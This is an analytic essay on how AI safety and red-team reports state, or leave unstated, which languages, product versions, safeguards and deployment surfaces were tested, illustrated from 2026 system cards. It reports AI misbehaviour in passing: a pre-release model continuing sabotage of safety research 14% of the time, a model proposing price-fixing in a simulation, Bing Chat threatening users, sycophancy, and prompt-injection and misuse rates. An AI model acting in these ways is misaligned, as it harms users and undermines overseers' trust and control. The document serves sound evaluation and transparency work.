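A report can state which languages were tested in one line, by naming those the testers used and adding "no others". Organisers who chose the languages in advance already have the list, and others can compile it from the attempts. A developer might object that nobody can test 7,000 languages, so any honest statement would consist mostly of omissions. That is a good reason not to demand complete testing, but it gives developers little reason to leave out the list.

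Developers often don't say which languages their safety tests covered. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documents for 38 speech models and found that those for 11 models reported safety tests and named the languages. For three of the 11, the tests included a language other than English. Documents for another three models discussed safety without specifying any language, which their developers could have corrected in a few words.

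A developer may reasonably want to make claims about languages it did not test, and there is some evidence to support doing so. Zhang and colleagues hid all the results for one language at a time and tried to predict them from the other nine. Given one safe and one unsafe result, their method ranked the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests in several languages can therefore help predict results in another, although a good ranking doesn't establish the failure rate in the new language. Neuwinger and colleagues found that extra safety training improved safety in languages absent from the training data nearly as much as in those included in it.

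The case is much weaker when English is the only language tested, as Olmo's results show, and it is also weaker for languages with little training data. Zhang and colleagues estimated how hard each request was for a model to handle safely, after allowing for the general effect of the language. They found that 44% of requests were still harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models also answered less consistently in less-resourced languages, so one clean run in such a language is weaker evidence than one in English.

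Suppose a developer tests 20 languages and finds no serious weakness in any. Even if it had picked the 20 at random, up to 14% of the 7,000 languages, or about 1,000, could still have one, by the formula behind the rule of three. Developers usually pick major languages, so the share of weak languages among the rest could be higher. This matters more for attackers, who can search for a weak language, than for ordinary users, most of whom speak a major one.

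Extending a result to an untested language is therefore most reasonable when a developer has tested the same model in several languages with different scripts and amounts of training data, and found similar rates in each. The claim should concern the same risk and kind of request, and the developer should label it as an inference. For instance, if Grok had performed equally well in all six languages xAI tested, xAI could fairly have said that it expected similar refusals of direct requests in Portuguese, but it would have had much less basis for the same claim about Javanese.

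A developer with good evidence that refusals carry over from text to speech could make a similar claim about spoken requests, but not about voice imitation, which has no counterpart in text. Local harms pose the same difficulty between languages. A clean result in Hindi on requests translated from American English is weak evidence about caste abuse in Hindi, and even weaker evidence about caste abuse in Punjabi.

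## Products, model versions and safeguards outside the test

A developer that had tested how its model responds to self-harm in Swahili, typed and spoken, would still have tested only one configuration of its product. The counselling service considering Grok might use xAI's app or connect its own software to the model through a programming interface (API). It could write its own instructions for the model, give it access to appointment records and let clients talk to it for hours. Each of these choices can change how the model answers someone in distress.

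### Why one model behaves differently in different places

A language model bases each answer on all the text it has received so far, of which the user's latest message may be a small part. In a chat app, the text usually begins with a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer writes and users rarely see. A company that uses the API normally writes its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model had become worse in some respects at conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that the company largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat app. A counselling service using the API would apparently get the weaker behaviour unless it wrote a similar prompt.

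An agent with tools is also exposed to indirect prompt injection, the attack used in Gray Swan's competition. The agent can cause harm through its actions as well as its answers, and it may receive a harmful task as a series of steps that each look ordinary. In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the input for its next one, so an odd tone can reinforce itself. The user also has more time to talk the model out of a refusal.

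Safeguards can also differ between routes. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate programs that look for requests on subjects such as hacking and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason.

A red-team result applies to the model version, system prompt, tools, safeguards and conversation length that were tested. Changing any of these can make the result a poor guide to the product. For example, OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4o refused to identify people by their voices in 83% of the cases where it should have, compared with 98% for the released version. In an automated audit by xAI, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of the scenarios where it worked as an agent, but in 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse.

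Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in models and overlook the systems built around them. But testers who mean to study a model can also end up studying its filters. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes a January 2025 test that sent unsafe requests to the model through OpenAI's API. The API rejected a large portion of them as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. The paper counts these rejections as safe answers and explains that the assessment covered the whole API system, not o3-mini in isolation. Without that explanation, a reader could have credited the model with the API's rejections, which would offer little assurance to anyone using o3-mini without the filter.

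### What developers disclose about the version they tested

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o includes a short, useful statement of which deployment surfaces were tested. Outside testers used an internal tool, then moved to the phone app in the last phase. External red-teaming of the API was still "ongoing". A company building on the API could tell from this that the published results came from other surfaces.

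The difference mattered because some safeguards were part of the app. For a limited trial of ChatGPT's voice mode, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing, to protect against copying music. In the same card, OpenAI describes GPT-4o as 50% cheaper in the API than an earlier model, so developers were probably already using it there. OpenAI does not say whether the API testers were still working on text, images or voice, and because it calls the testing "ongoing", later readers cannot tell how it ended.

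OpenAI's December 2024 card for o1 reports tests of two versions of the model. External red-teaming and the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities used a near-final version, while the main tests of harmful requests used the released one. OpenAI said the training in between had improved the model's formatting and ability to follow instructions, and judged that the earlier results still applied. Readers can at least see which results depend on that judgement. xAI similarly gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 but reports most of its own results for the released one.

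Customers can use Grok 4.20 in a single-agent mode or in a multi-agent mode, in which several subagents work on a request. In xAI's main table of misuse tests, both modes have a violation rate of 0.00 on ordinary harmful requests in chat. On AgentHarm, a set of explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, the single-agent mode has a rate of 0.30, and the multi-agent column has a dash instead of a rate.

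xAI doesn't explain that dash. It does explain a similar one elsewhere in the card, for a test of honesty called MASK, which requires changes to the system prompt that would interfere with the subagents' instructions. The same difficulty might apply to AgentHarm, but xAI does not say so, and it also leaves unexplained a third dash, for a test of prompt injection. There is a general notice that tests used single-agent mode unless stated otherwise. From this a reader can guess that nobody ran the multi-agent test, but cannot tell whether xAI tried and failed, ran out of time or saw no need.

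The missing figure matters because the single-agent model did far worse on AgentHarm than in chat. The two tests use different requests, so the tools may not explain the whole gap, but a rate of 0.00 in chat is no reason to expect a low rate for malicious tasks in multi-agent mode.

### Bing Chat and Grok's image editing

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, in February 2023. Within days, users had published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a reporter for *The New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, during a conversation of about two hours. Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. The company then limited conversations to five turns.

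Microsoft and OpenAI had red-teamed the system before launch, but Microsoft's public explanations did not give the length of the test conversations. Later that month, Microsoft wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. The tests therefore probably did not cover long conversations, but the public record doesn't show whether the companies overlooked them or excluded them deliberately. The five-turn limit was a sensible response because it brought the product closer to conditions that Microsoft had presumably tested. By the time of the GPT-4o card, OpenAI was recording whether testers in each phase held conversations of one turn or several, but it did not say how many turns.

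The public record is even thinner for Grok's image editing. In January 2026, users of X used Grok to alter photographs so that women and children appeared undressed. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced restrictions on 14 January after a global backlash. Canada's Privacy Commissioner later concluded that xAI had broken privacy law by not having "appropriate safeguards from the outset", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

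A finding that safeguards were missing does not show whether xAI tested the feature. xAI might have tested it, found the problem and launched anyway, or it might never have looked, and these sources do not show which. The Grok 4.20 card, published three months after the scandal, mentions that the model has an image-generation tool on grok.com and X but reports no test of what that tool produces. The low violation rates in chat are therefore no evidence about the image feature behind the scandal.

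In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, Riana Pfefferkorn discussed the legal barrier to testing for child abuse images. That barrier may be part of the explanation, but it would not have stopped xAI from testing the tool on photographs of consenting adults.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. In it the company disclosed a safeguard against requests for help in developing frontier language models, for example in building the infrastructure to train them. Unlike the classifiers for hacking and biology, this safeguard did not notify the user. According to the original passage, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers less effective rather than hand the request to another model. Its methods included altering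 the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal calculations as it writes.

An evaluator who set Fable 5 such a task and got a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. But a test of how well the model helps with AI research might consist almost entirely of requests that the safeguard affects. Reading the system card did not solve this problem, because nothing marked the affected answers.

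Critics objected immediately. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an "under the table fashion", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, describing the policy as "secret sabotage". Anthropic soon apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller explanation, in which the company argued that a visible safeguard takes time to develop because it has to withstand people probing it. The company said it could ship a hidden safeguard sooner and make it narrower, with very few false alarms. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

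Anthropic's argument is reasonable for attackers, but it doesn't explain why evaluators couldn't be told either. The company could have given trusted evaluators a version that marked the affected answers. It did record the change in the system card's changelog on 11 June, so readers can see that the current description replaced an earlier one.

Fable 5's safeguards made the model hard to test even when they were visible. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators dealt with requests that the safeguards had blocked or passed to Opus 4.8.

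| Evaluator and test | Treatment of flagged requests | Score for "Fable 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Opus answers counted | 64.9, first place |
| Vals AI, graduate-level science questions | Opus answers counted | 93.18%, second place |
| Vals AI, the same questions | Every refusal counted as a failure | 55.56%, 94th place |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks | Only tasks that Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% |
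| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks | Only tasks passed to Opus | 17.6% |

Both of Vals AI's science scores are correct. The higher one measures what a customer gets with the fallback switched on, and the lower one measures what a customer gets without it. Neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw only that would not have suspected a problem. In Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

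The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its main tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation would not submit its private puzzles on those terms. The omission had nothing to do with the model's abilities or risks, but readers could learn this only because the foundation explained it.

Anthropic also kept changing the safeguards. It withdrew Fable 5 in June under US export controls and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the attack that had led to the ban in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). In August it cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).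 A June test of the safeguards could therefore understate how well the later product blocks that attack and overstate how much biology it blocks, even though the product's name had not changed.

### When results carry over to a similar version

Developers often defend such gaps by saying that the tested version was close enough to the released one. This defense has some merit, because companies change their products so often that if every change invalidated the results, no report would stay valid for more than a few weeks.

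Sometimes there is very good evidence that two products are similar. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards. Andon Labs tested Fable 5 in a simulation of a vending-machine business, where it proposed fixing prices with its competitors. Anthropic notes that no part of this test triggered a fallback to Opus, which anyone with the logs could check, so the results apply equally to Mythos 5.

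Elsewhere in the same card the evidence is weaker. For red-teaming on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare this version with the final Mythos 5 but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That is plausible for a test of the model's knowledge, but it would be a bad assumption for a test of refusals, because the two versions differed in their refusal training.

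The UK AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5. It placed the model partway through simulated work in which an AI had begun to sabotage safety research, and found that the model actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with at most 2% for three older Claude models. The institute reran its tests on the released versions of the older models, but not on the released Mythos 5. The 14% figure may well hold for the version customers use, but a rerun would have settled whether it does.

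Small changes can have unexpected effects on safety. OpenAI considered its April 2025 update to GPT-4o subtle, but the update made the model sycophantic and the company had to withdraw it. For o1, OpenAI judged that better instruction-following did not affect its earlier results. It may have been right, but xAI later found that the same kind of improvement could increase cooperation with misuse. Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 16% of agent scenarios whether or not the system prompt encouraged it. For Grok 4.20, such a prompt raised the rate from 18% to 32%, which xAI attributes to the model's better obedience to system prompts. A developer that had carried over the Grok 4 result would have missed this increase.

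Adding a safeguard can create a new target for attack. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also share weights, in September. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack on the safeguarded product ran on the fallback model. Testers who had attacked only Fable 5.1 would have found none of them. The safeguards also lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on a test of computer tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic printed both models' scores in one table, with a footnote explaining the gap, so readers could see the effect of the safeguards.

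To show that a result carries over from one version to another, a developer should first list what changed, including the system prompt, tools and filters, and then compare both versions on the behaviour in question. Equal scores in mathematics are not evidence that two versions behave the same way in conversations about self-harm. Two versions can also match on one safety test and differ on another. For example, Grok 4.20's two modes had nearly the same refusal rates in chat, but the error in how confident the model was in its answers was 0.19 in single-agent mode and 0.26 in multi-agent mode.

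The comparison can take far fewer attempts than the original exercise. Suppose testers made 10,000 attempts on the old version and all of them failed. They can draw 300 of these at random and send them to the new version. If all 300 fail again, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the 10,000 would succeed on a single try. The rule suits this case better than most red-teaming because the testers are sampling at random from a known list. They should also resend any previously successful attacks that the developer says it has fixed.

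A model may resist familiar attacks and still fail against new ones, so testers also need to try some new attacks aimed at whatever changed, such as the fallback model or a new tool. If the only change is that users can have longer conversations, testers should hold longer conversations too. A developer that has done none of this can still follow the example of Anthropic's footnote and write that it expects the two versions to behave alike but has not compared them.

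## How often published reports say what was not tested

Anthropic's footnote is a good example, but it comes from a single card. A researcher could measure how common such statements are by sampling red-team reports and counting how many name something the testers left out. Every report should name something, because every exercise leaves something out. The studies discussed here measured related things, such as whether developers published examples of harmful answers or their benchmark settings, so they are indirect evidence on whether coverage statements are rare. Transparency indices are even less direct evidence, because they score companies on disclosure in general.

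The closest figures cover which languages were tested. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed speech models and found 14 with documents that discussed safety. For 11 of those, the developers named the languages they had tested. That is a fairly good record, but naming the languages tested is easier than naming those left out.

Some scoring schemes would not record a developer's admission that it skipped a test. In the 2025 study of social impacts by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, a developer that wrote "we did not test for bias" would presumably have scored 0, as would one that never mentioned bias. The low scores in that study therefore show that developers published little about these tests, but not how often they admitted to skipping them.

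### Six early exercises

For their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-team exercises in detail: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on the older language model Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON. They found the cases by searching for reports and news stories, and did not intend them to represent the whole field.

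Among other questions, the researchers asked which risks each exercise might have missed. They could answer this using their own judgement, even where the organisers had admitted nothing. The survey is therefore better evidence that early exercises had gaps than that their organisers failed to mention them.

The survey does record how much organisers disclosed about their findings. In three of the six cases, they published specific examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic released every attack from its crowdworker exercise, while OpenAI and DeepMind published examples but not the full set of attempts. Anthropic withheld the details of its national-security tests on Claude 2 because it considered them too sensitive. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what expert testers cost. Feffer and colleagues attribute the variation largely to the lack of any standard procedure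 or requirement for reporting.

Three out of six is a very rough figure. Even if the cases had been a random sample, the true share of exercises with published examples could have been anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The cases are also old. The full release is still instructive, because outsiders can look for gaps in a complete set of attempts themselves, whereas with a handful of examples they depend on what the organisers chose to write about the rest.

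### What 101,843 benchmark results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers benchmarks on a much larger scale, with public records on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. To decide what a good record should contain, the researchers started with 748 candidate papers, kept the 52 that proposed ways to evaluate AI systems or report the results, and extracted 730 recommendations. Two reviewers coded these independently and agreed closely. The researchers also interviewed 12 people who run evaluations, build AI systems or work on policy. Software then filled in as many of the resulting fields as it could from existing sources.

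The records for the typical benchmark contained only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for. With each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method counted as one result, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or the limit on answer length. Where developers and third parties had reported on the same thing, developers' reports included the settings 0.0% of the time and third parties' reports included them 16.6% of the time.

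Missing settings make it hard to resolve disagreements between reported scores. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second score to check it against.

The 96.5% is best read as the share of results for which a user of the database would be missing something. The share of original reports with the same fault may be lower, since a developer may have put the setting in a long document from which nobody transferred it. The figure describes benchmark results, not red-team findings. Developers who don't record the settings of tests they ran may also be unlikely to list the tests they didn't run, but this is a guess, because a company could be careless about settings and still be careful about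 exclusions.

The database's design matters more for coverage statements than any of these percentages. Reuel and colleagues included only items likely to appear in published documents, because earlier reporting tools had asked evaluators for too much and few had used them. They left process decisions, such as commitments made before a test begins, to preregistration, in which researchers publicly record a plan before carrying it out. Leaving Swahili out of the plan is one such decision, so the database would not normally record it, even though the database is intended partly to help readers see what reports omit.

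With 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, there are about 3.7 million possible pairs. The 101,843 results cover at most 2.8% of them, and fewer if some pairs have several results. Not every blank needs filling, since there is no point in giving a speech test to a model that handles only text. But some of the missing results would matter to somebody, and a reader can't identify them from the blanks alone.

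Several other groups have proposed standard ways to report evaluations, including STREAM, which covers chemical and biological evaluations. Reuel and colleagues compared their system with 15 earlier tools and standards, and classed STREAM as covering part of what a reporting framework needs. They say none of the 15 came with a tool for monitoring what developers report. Without such a tool, a standard produces no figures on how many developers follow it.

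The most relevant of the 15 for languages and modalities is a short form with a confusingly similar name, proposed in *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for the page where people download or use a model, and has fields for the model's safety tests and for the modalities and languages in which the developer evaluated it. The sample card for Olmo 2, an open model, lists one language, "en" (English). A similar entry for the newer Olmo model, which Neuwinger and colleagues found much weaker in translation than in English, would at least have shown customers that the developer had not evaluated it in other languages.

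Dhar and colleagues kept the form short because long forms go unfilled. They want developers to report whatever evaluations they have run, even if the list is incomplete, so the form has no field for what was left out, only space for free-text footnotes. They also prepared sample cards for three popular models and describe how hard it was to gather consistent details. Customers will probably have more trouble than researchers who are looking for this information.

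### Two system cards from September 2026

The documents that leading developers publish with their main models contain far more than benchmark results. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies released successors in November. The table gives examples of each card's statements about coverage. Both companies have long published such cards, so these examples don't show how the rest of the industry reports.

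| Item | Anthropic (page) | OpenAI (section) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Names seven areas of evaluation (11) | Fixed test of attacks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity (5.1.1) |
| Modalities | Model produces only text (11) | Tests requests that combine text and images (4.2) |
| Deployment surfaces | Tests prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and browsing (84–88) | Includes chats connected to outside services (4.1.3) |
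| Model version | Final version unless otherwise specified (12) | Scores for older models may come from later versions of them (2) |
| Safeguards | Fable or Mythos, as noted for each test (12) | Off for the main harmful-request tests (4.1.1), on for tests concerning teenagers (4.1.2) |
| Known limitations | Section on blind spots of the automated behavioural audit (106) | Requests chosen to be hard, so error rates do not represent normal use (4.1.1) |

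Nearly every entry describes what the developer tested, so the reader has to infer what was not tested. The counselling service from earlier sections would need to do this carefully. OpenAI's fixed test of attacks on the model's refusals covers three risk areas, which don't include self-harm. OpenAI tests self-harm elsewhere in the card, in conversations where the danger is clear only from the whole exchange. It reports those results with and without a safeguard that passes on warning signs from other conversations. The service could learn quite a lot from the two sets of tests, provided it noticed that they measure different things.

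OpenAI measured the results for teenagers with its under-18 protections in place. These protections apply to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, so a 15-year-old client may not get the behaviour OpenAI measured if the service's software sends messages to the model without any sign of the client's age.

It is harder to find which languages were tested in either card. Anthropic writes on page 11 that Claude's output quality varies by language, and its card lists a section on multilingual performance among the capability tests. No heading in the card's safety sections mentions languages, and neither does any heading in the first nine sections of OpenAI's card, which contain most of its safety results apart from those on catastrophic risks. A reader who wants to know whether the self-harm tests were in English has to search the individual sections.

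Anthropic's card is clearer about which versions were tested. Its results come from the final versions of the models unless it specifies otherwise. It also states which of the two products each evaluation used, Mythos 5.1 for what the model can do or Fable 5.1 for what ordinary customers will get. It adds that outside evaluators tested different versions, some trained to refuse harmful requests and some not.

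On page 11, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the model with certain safeguards relaxed for approved users, but on page 12 it describes the same product as having "no safeguards". The tests probably ran on the model without any filters, which would suit a test of its abilities. But an approved biology laboratory that uses Mythos 5.1 may still have some filters, and the laboratory can't tell from these two pages whether the published results apply to its version.

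OpenAI gives one of the most explicit statements of what it did not test. It has dropped two older tests of prompt injection, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between them. The reason is sensible, but readers will no longer see whether a later model does worse on those tests. OpenAI may drop more tests for the same reason. Astra scored 99.99% on its test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, which OpenAI also describes as saturated.

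The card also changed after publication. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark, which it had run with the wrong configuration. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. A copy saved on the day of release would have the wrong health scores and nothing about dots. The change log makes both changes easy to find, which is much better than changing the card silently, but readers have to check it to learn of them.

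The November cards seem to continue these practices, with some rearrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards. In the blog review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the card's opening section and those of earlier cards. That section included the rule about versions in September, so the rule probably remains.

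OpenAI moved more material. In September, its assessment of catastrophic risks was the tenth section, starting after page 70, and the tests of attacks on refusals had their own section. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the assessment comes near the front, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists those tests as part of it. A reader who wants to know whether OpenAI has dropped a test since September must first match up the two layouts.

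### General disclaimers and specific exclusions

Whether coverage statements are rare depends heavily on what counts as one. Many cards include a disclaimer that testing can't find everything. A sentence that would still be true in another company's card is this kind of disclaimer rather than a specific exclusion, because it contains no information about the particular exercise.

OpenAI added a general caveat and a specific one to the Astra card in a single revision on 9 September. The general caveat, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", is true of any test of any model. For the specific one, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This helps readers weigh the results. A model may do well on a test that resembles its training without being any safer elsewhere, so results on tests built afterwards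 deserve somewhat more weight.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a close reading of eight safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, gives more examples. Samadi notes that OpenAI included a general disclaimer in its GPT-4 card, describing the card as not comprehensive and its examples as illustrative. OpenAI gave more specific caveats in the o1 card. It noted that some tests used a near-final version of the model, and warned that its tests for dangerous capabilities gave a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting, further training, additional tools or longer runs might reveal more.

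The warning about a lower bound falls between the two kinds. It would be true of most models, so it fails the copying test. But readers can learn from it which way the result is likely to be wrong and which methods might change it. Someone comparing o1 with another model could ask whether that model's developer had tried those methods.

Samadi didn't score the documents or count their caveats, so the analysis can't show how common strong or weak documentation is. It is one person's interpretation of documents chosen to show differences between companies. Its distinction between strong and weak documentation is still useful. Stronger documents let an outsider follow the steps from a test result to the decision to release the model, while weaker ones give a polished conclusion without the rule behind it, the test conditions or the exact model version.

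Even when a developer lists every test, failing to state which results would change its conclusion is a serious omission. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the biological tests of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that the model's scores had risen but remained too low to reach the next risk threshold, and Mowshowitz asks what higher score would have reached it. In one exercise, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers cannot tell whether a 5 would have changed Anthropic's conclusion or whether the company would have found a reason to discount it.

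In Anthropic's defence, fixing a number in advance is difficult when nobody knows how well a test predicts real harm, and a company that relied on one poorly chosen number could make a worse decision than one that weighed all the evidence. But a company can use judgement and still explain what would have changed its mind. Anthropic came close to this in September when it tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run political influence campaigns. The score fell within the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. This explanation gives readers who disagree enough information to challenge the judgement.

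The leading developers do disclose some omissions. The two September cards contain several specific ones, including the dropped tests and the missing safeguards. Neither card appears to have a full coverage statement that lists the untested risk areas, languages, modalities and deployment surfaces in one place. Anthropic's contents list includes a heading for blind spots, but it covers only those of the automated behavioural audit. None of the headings in OpenAI's first nine sections mentions omissions. Reuel and colleagues found large gaps in ordinary benchmark records, so most other developers probably disclose less than these two, but this evidence is not enough to estimate a percentage.

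A direct count would be fairly easy. Two people could independently read a random sample of cards and record, for each kind of omission, whether the developer named it, gave only a general disclaimer or wrote nothing. They would need a separate category for omissions that a reader can infer from a complete list of tests, because counting them as silence would be unfair to developers who describe their tests well. They would also need to read the appendices and change logs, where some of the most specific statements appear.

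### Whether longer documents state more

A longer card has room for more exclusions, but much of the extra length covers other material. Anthropic's September card has about 210 pages. Roughly 40 of them report capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, while the section on the blind spots of the behavioural audit takes up about one page. Anthropic discloses more than that page suggests, because other limitations appear throughout the document next to the results they affect. Even so, most of the length comes from describing more tests, and each additional test has its own omissions.

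Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard against helping with AI research in its June card for Fable 5, which was 319 pages long, so length did not prevent an important admission. Brevity did not prevent disclosure either, since xAI named the six languages of its refusal tests for Grok 4 in one sentence. These are only single cases, and a proper comparison would require counting the specific exclusions in many cards.

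Length can also make omissions harder to find. Samadi argues that it "can create its own opacity", and that a comprehensive report can make readers confident before they have understood its limits. Samadi's example is Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, the most expansive of the eight documents, with appendices, scorecards and confidence intervals. Samadi still rates parts of it highly, especially Meta's distinction between risk before and after safeguards. Dhar and colleagues similarly describe OpenAI's GPT-4o card as thorough but so long and complex that the people who need it underuse it.

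Many people will therefore rely on somebody else's summary. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, concentrates on what is new and skips material that looks as expected. That suits regular readers, but such a review will leave out any limitation that a developer repeats in every card, and a newcomer who reads only the review may never learn of it.

Splitting the material among several documents doesn't solve the problem. Google DeepMind published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. The card states that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but readers need the separate report to learn what those levels are. Samadi thinks such a set can be clearer than one long report if readers get a stable route through it. But people pass around the short card by itself. Anthropic's September card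 also relies on another document, the company's August 2026 Risk Report, to explain why the company now rates alignment risks as low instead of very low.

A short document can be very specific about coverage. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a blog post that summarises an outside test of biological risks and leaves the details to a longer technical report. Near the top, SecureBio lists the versions it tested, which shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. They included one with the biological filters switched off, one with neither filters nor trained refusals, and some with the full protections that customers would get. SecureBio also says that it received access on 26 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

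The list of versions was essential for understanding the results. In one test, SecureBio asked for help with evading screening. With full protections, every version refused every request. But an early version rarely refused with the filters off, so the filters accounted for nearly all of its refusals. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. A post that said only "the model refused every request" would have been true of the full product from the first day of testing, but it would have left out how rarely the early version refused without filters.

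## How silence about coverage is read as assurance

SecureBio's readers could see which versions it had tested and which refusals depended on the filters. Leaving out such details deprives readers of information, and it may also lead them to trust a system more than the tests justify. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Testers list in their report what they tested.
2. They do not list what they left out.
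3. Readers do not lower their confidence to allow for the omissions.
4. Readers then act on more confidence than the tests support.

If all four are true, a developer can mislead people, even unintentionally, with a report in which every sentence is accurate.

The premises about reports are roughly right. Most reports probably lack a full list of omissions, although the leading developers name some specific ones.

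The argument depends mainly on its premises about readers. If readers assumed the worst about everything a report left out, silence would make them cautious instead of overconfident.

### What auditors do when evidence is missing

Assurance involves a claim, the evidence for it, and the scope of the tests that produced the evidence. The counselling service considering Grok might want assurance that the chatbot will not give dangerous advice to clients in distress. The evidence might be 300 conversations in which testers tried and failed to get such advice, and the scope might be typed conversations in English with adults. The evidence supports the claim for those conversations. The developer needs to either gather other evidence for teenagers and Swahili speakers or narrow the claim to exclude them. If the developer publishes the result without the scope, the service may well assume that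 the tests covered its planned use.

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because investors rely on their reports without seeing their work. International standards distinguish two levels of assurance. In an annual audit, the auditor gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and states a positive opinion, for instance that the accounts give a true and fair view of the company's finances. In a review of half-year figures, an accountant usually gives only limited assurance. The accountant mainly questions managers and checks whether the figures look plausible, then states a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the figures are seriously wrong. The accountant must also tell readers that the review was less extensive than an audit and gives less assurance.

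A null result from a red-team exercise resembles the accountant's negative conclusion, but professional standards govern the accountant's work, and red teams have no agreed equivalent. "We found no serious problems" could follow three weeks of work by experts or an afternoon's work by one employee.

Auditors must also qualify their opinion when they could not examine something important. Suppose a company keeps its stock in ten warehouses, and a flood prevents the auditor from counting the stock in one of them or checking it any other way. If the missing evidence could matter but affects only a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, saying that the accounts are fair except for possible errors in that stock. If it could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor declines to give any opinion. The missing evidence alone is enough to require one of these responses,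 even if the auditor doesn't suspect that anything is wrong in the flooded warehouse.

Auditors must qualify their opinion when the evidence they have cannot represent the evidence they lack. They don't have to list every invoice they didn't open, because a well-chosen sample represents the rest. The same distinction is useful in red-teaming. A tester who sends only a good sample of English requests doesn't need to list the unsent English ones, but does need to say that Swahili was not tested, because the English sample doesn't represent it.

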